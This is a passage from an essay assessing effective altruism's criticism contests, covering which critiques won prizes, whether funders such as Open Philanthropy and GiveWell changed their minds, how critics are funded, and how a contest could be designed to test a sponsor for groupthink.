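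Corrections did best in the contest. Nine prizes, worth $64,000 or 53% of the money, went to reviews of work by particular organizations. These included Jennifer Lin's $20,000 review of Open Philanthropy's main report on AI timelines and Nuño Sempere's $5,000 criticism of the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. An anonymous writer won $5,000 for listing the failings of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was helping to run the contest. These awards count in the movement's favor. But another $5,000 winner, who reviewed a charity evaluator, also withheld their name, so even prizewinning critics of specific organizations sometimes preferred to stay anonymous.

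The philosopher David Thorstad won $1,000 for one of the clearest challenges to a priority. He argued that a high risk of extinction makes it *less* valuable to reduce the risk now, unless the danger will soon pass. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive 4 more centuries (0.8/0.2), and halving the risk in this century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2% per century, halving this century's risk raises the expected survival from 49 centuries to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, far below the astronomical numbers longtermists often cite.

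The gain becomes enormous only if later centuries are much safer. With a 20% risk in this century and 0.01% in each one after it, halving this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from 8,000 to 9,000. A longtermist who puts AI first because of its effect on the distant future therefore has to defend what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Someone who puts AI first to protect people alive today doesn't need that hypothesis. The judges liked Thorstad's model but thought he had said too little about why people might accept the hypothesis. They gave another $1,000 to the reader who made that case in the comments.

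Criticisms that challenged power won the least prize money. Even by a generous count, only two of the public winners were of this kind: Jan Kulveit's list of ways that money can make things worse, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's attack on the contest itself. Each won $1,000, so together they received less than 2% of the money. The organizers didn't publish a breakdown of all the entries, so we can't tell whether such critics did worse than others or few of them entered.

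One losing entry, by an author writing as Sven Rone, argued that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried's donations gave the movement a conflict of interest. Rone's example was 80,000 Hours, a career advice group in the movement that had covered Bankman-Fried very favorably. FTX, whose money was paying for the prizes, collapsed about a month after the judges announced the winners. The essay then became famous, although it hadn't predicted fraud.

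The loss of Rone's essay is weak evidence that the judges protected their sponsor, because 91% of all entries lost. If a biased panel was certain to reject the essay and a fair one had a 91% chance of rejecting it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The essay was probably better than average, since one judge later recommended it in public while disagreeing with parts of it. If a fair panel had only a 50% chance of rejecting it, the ratio rises to 2, which is still weak evidence of bias. Another judge thought that a different losing entry, on demographics and power in the movement, had deserved at least $5,000.

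### Whether anyone changed their mind

The clearest change concerned deworming, a treatment for children with parasitic worms. Michael Plant and two coauthors argued that GiveWell had overestimated how long the benefits last. GiveWell agreed that its model should allow more for fading benefits, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. They received $1,000 for the criticism. Plant had already spent years trying to get GiveWell's attention, and he and his coauthors might have published without a contest, so the prize may deserve little of the credit.

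GiveWell also followed up on its own contest. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*, a page that collects related posts, lists a reply to an entry on iron fortification in India and a plan for handling uncertainty in GiveWell's models, the subject of Bates's complaint. Helen Longino's norms require this kind of uptake. GiveWell is unusually well placed to provide it because critics can show that a specific number in its spreadsheets is wrong, while AI safety funders have few spreadsheets of that kind.

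Some judges of the 2022 contest reported that their views had shifted. One moved toward an entry's claim that most problems differ by less than a factor of 100 in how easy they are to make progress on, though the entry didn't win. Another became less convinced by part of Open Philanthropy's argument about AI timelines after reading Lin. A judge who read 170 entries found dozens of new points but said that most critics repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. The judge acknowledged that this could mean that the movement ignores its critics or that the critics don't read one another.

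Open Philanthropy's judges changed their views less. Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less about AI, and one put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. In the discussion of the results, a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had shifted. Jason Schukraft replied that its staff held varied opinions and that the entries hadn't collectively moved the judges "a ton". He added that the contest had been looking for the best challenges to their view. The announcement didn't give the judges' estimates before and after reading the entries, so outsiders can't tell how much their views changed.

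Open Philanthropy's much larger spending on AI in later years doesn't prove that it ignored the winners, since people seldom change their views much on this subject, even after weeks of adversarial collaboration. Forecasters in the tournament that Open Philanthropy honored also underestimated AI progress, so a funder that had deferred to them would have been worse prepared. A sponsor can be right to reject a good challenge, but it needs to explain its reasons.

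### What the contests' critics disagree about

Carla Zoe Cremer saw the 2022 contest as a substitute for reform. She wrote in Vox that since before the contest, people had been praising her complaints about the movement's insularity, agreeing with them and then doing very little.

Scott Alexander had offered an explanation for that pattern while the contest was still open, in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. He argued that people enjoy broad criticism because it doesn't accuse anyone in particular. Psychiatrists, he wrote, will happily agree that their profession is systemically racist, but get annoyed if you ask why they prescribe one form of ketamine instead of a closely related one. Broad attacks on effective altruism were among the most popular posts on its own forum, while Sempere's review of criminal justice grants led to arguments about his math and whether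 he had been unfair to identifiable people. Alexander thought a movement was more likely to find its deep mistakes by collecting many small, specific failures than by inviting people to denounce its worldview.

Mowshowitz argued nearly the reverse. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he listed 21 assumptions he thought the organizers had made, including utilitarianism, the distribution of money through grant applications, and the need to protect the movement's reputation. He praised them for paying critics at all, but he thought their criteria, read closely, amounted to instructions to hold back. Asking for constructive criticism, for example, discourages people who have found a problem but not a solution. He would have judged entries only by whether they changed minds. In a later comment, he called his own essay "largely a failed experiment" that had won a small prize without persuading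 people.

The results fit Mowshowitz's description of the contest better than Alexander's description of the movement, since specific corrections took more than half the money. But neither account deals properly with criticism that is both specific and about power. A claim that a named donor's money has bought friendly coverage is too pointed for everyone to agree with comfortably, and correcting a spreadsheet won't answer it. The rules made such a claim awkward to submit, because Vaintrob and colleagues urged entrants not to criticize an individual's actions or question their motives, especially without asking the person first. That is a sensible way to prevent personal attacks, but it also discourages complaints about who holds power, which nearly always involve particular people in a field with a handful of major donors.

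Cremer's proposals were of this kind. They were specific, and adopting them would have taken decisions away from the people she was trying to persuade. An essay contest is a poor way to judge such proposals when those people, or their colleagues, choose the winners.

### Critics on the payroll and off it

The field has paid some critics salaries rather than prizes. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said he became a critic partly because it was his job. In 2020, as universities were withdrawing job offers, he took a postdoctoral post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, and he used much of that time to argue against it. He is now a professor at Vanderbilt University, remains affiliated with the institute and writes a critical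 blog called Reflective Altruism. He says he has never been a member of the effective altruism movement.

Thorstad admires effective altruism's work on poverty and global health, but thinks its focus on extinction from AI has done harm. In his view, lobbying over extinction provoked a backlash that made it harder to regulate present dangers such as fraud and deepfake pornography. He also complains that philanthropic money has pulled academic work on AI ethics away from its core questions, on a scale that universities can't match. Pierson and Gibert, who started their podcast with a grant from effective altruists, introduced him as one of the movement's best critics.

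The field paid Thorstad to study its ideas, gave him a prize for attacking one of them, and helped pay for a program on which he attacked several more. This counts against the idea that its funders punish all serious dissent. However, he mostly criticizes arguments, and he does so from a university post. Someone who criticizes a grantmaker's decisions and has to apply to that grantmaker again next year is in a much weaker position. It therefore helps to ask how easily a critic's funder could stop paying, since a three-year contract or a professor's salary gives much better protection than an annual grant.

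The same question applies to publications. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI Frontiers published the essay in which Williams called effective altruism too close to the AI industry and too willing to hand the future over to AI. The site has also published an attack by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety on utilitarians at AI companies. AI Frontiers asks readers for donations, but we can't tell from that who its main backers are. If they are AI safety funders, then people in the field are paying to publish fierce attacks on the movement many of them came from. Otherwise, the essay shows only that someone will publish such attacks.

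Even in the first case, Williams's essay would be weak evidence that the field tolerates criticism of its own premises. Hendrycks and Williams both think advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and they object that effective altruists are the wrong people to deal with it. A better test would be whether AI safety funders also pay for work by people who think the danger is exaggerated. Luke Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded some people like that, and its 2023 prizes are public examples.

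### How a contest could test for groupthink

A contest is informative about whether its sponsor is open-minded if a closed-minded sponsor would probably do badly in it. None of the four contests met that standard, though a sponsor could design a better contest by combining features of them.

The judges should come from outside the field and have no grants to lose. The Future Fund's panel of superforecasters came closest to this, but it would have reviewed only some of the entries, and the fund kept the final decision on the largest prizes. A sponsor could let a prominent skeptic such as Arvind Narayanan choose half the judges.

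The sponsor should also say in advance what would change its decisions. Beckstead's thresholds concerned his beliefs, but a funder can lower its estimate of the risk from 15% to 7% and still make the same grants. Coefficient Giving could name ten large commitments, say which findings would lead it to cut each one, and invite critics to supply the evidence. Entrants should state whether they believe their own arguments, since Charlan Nemeth found that assigned dissent persuades people less than sincere dissent.

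The sponsor should publish an answer to each winning criticism within a year, saying whether it accepts the point, why, and what it has done in response. GiveWell has done this for some of its critics. A public list of accepted points would also show whether critics keep repeating themselves because nobody has fixed the problems they raised.

Suppose outside judges pick ten strong challenges, each to a different commitment. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that an open-minded funder has a 20% chance of changing course on any one of them, and a funder suffering from groupthink has a 2% chance. The chance of no changes is then about 11% for the open-minded funder (0.8¹⁰) and 82% for the other (0.98¹⁰), so ten refusals would be about 7.6 times as likely from the funder suffering from groupthink. Exactly two changes would be about 20 times as likely from the open-minded funder. The calculation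 assumes that the ten decisions are independent and that all of them matter, so the outside judges should choose the commitments rather than the funder.
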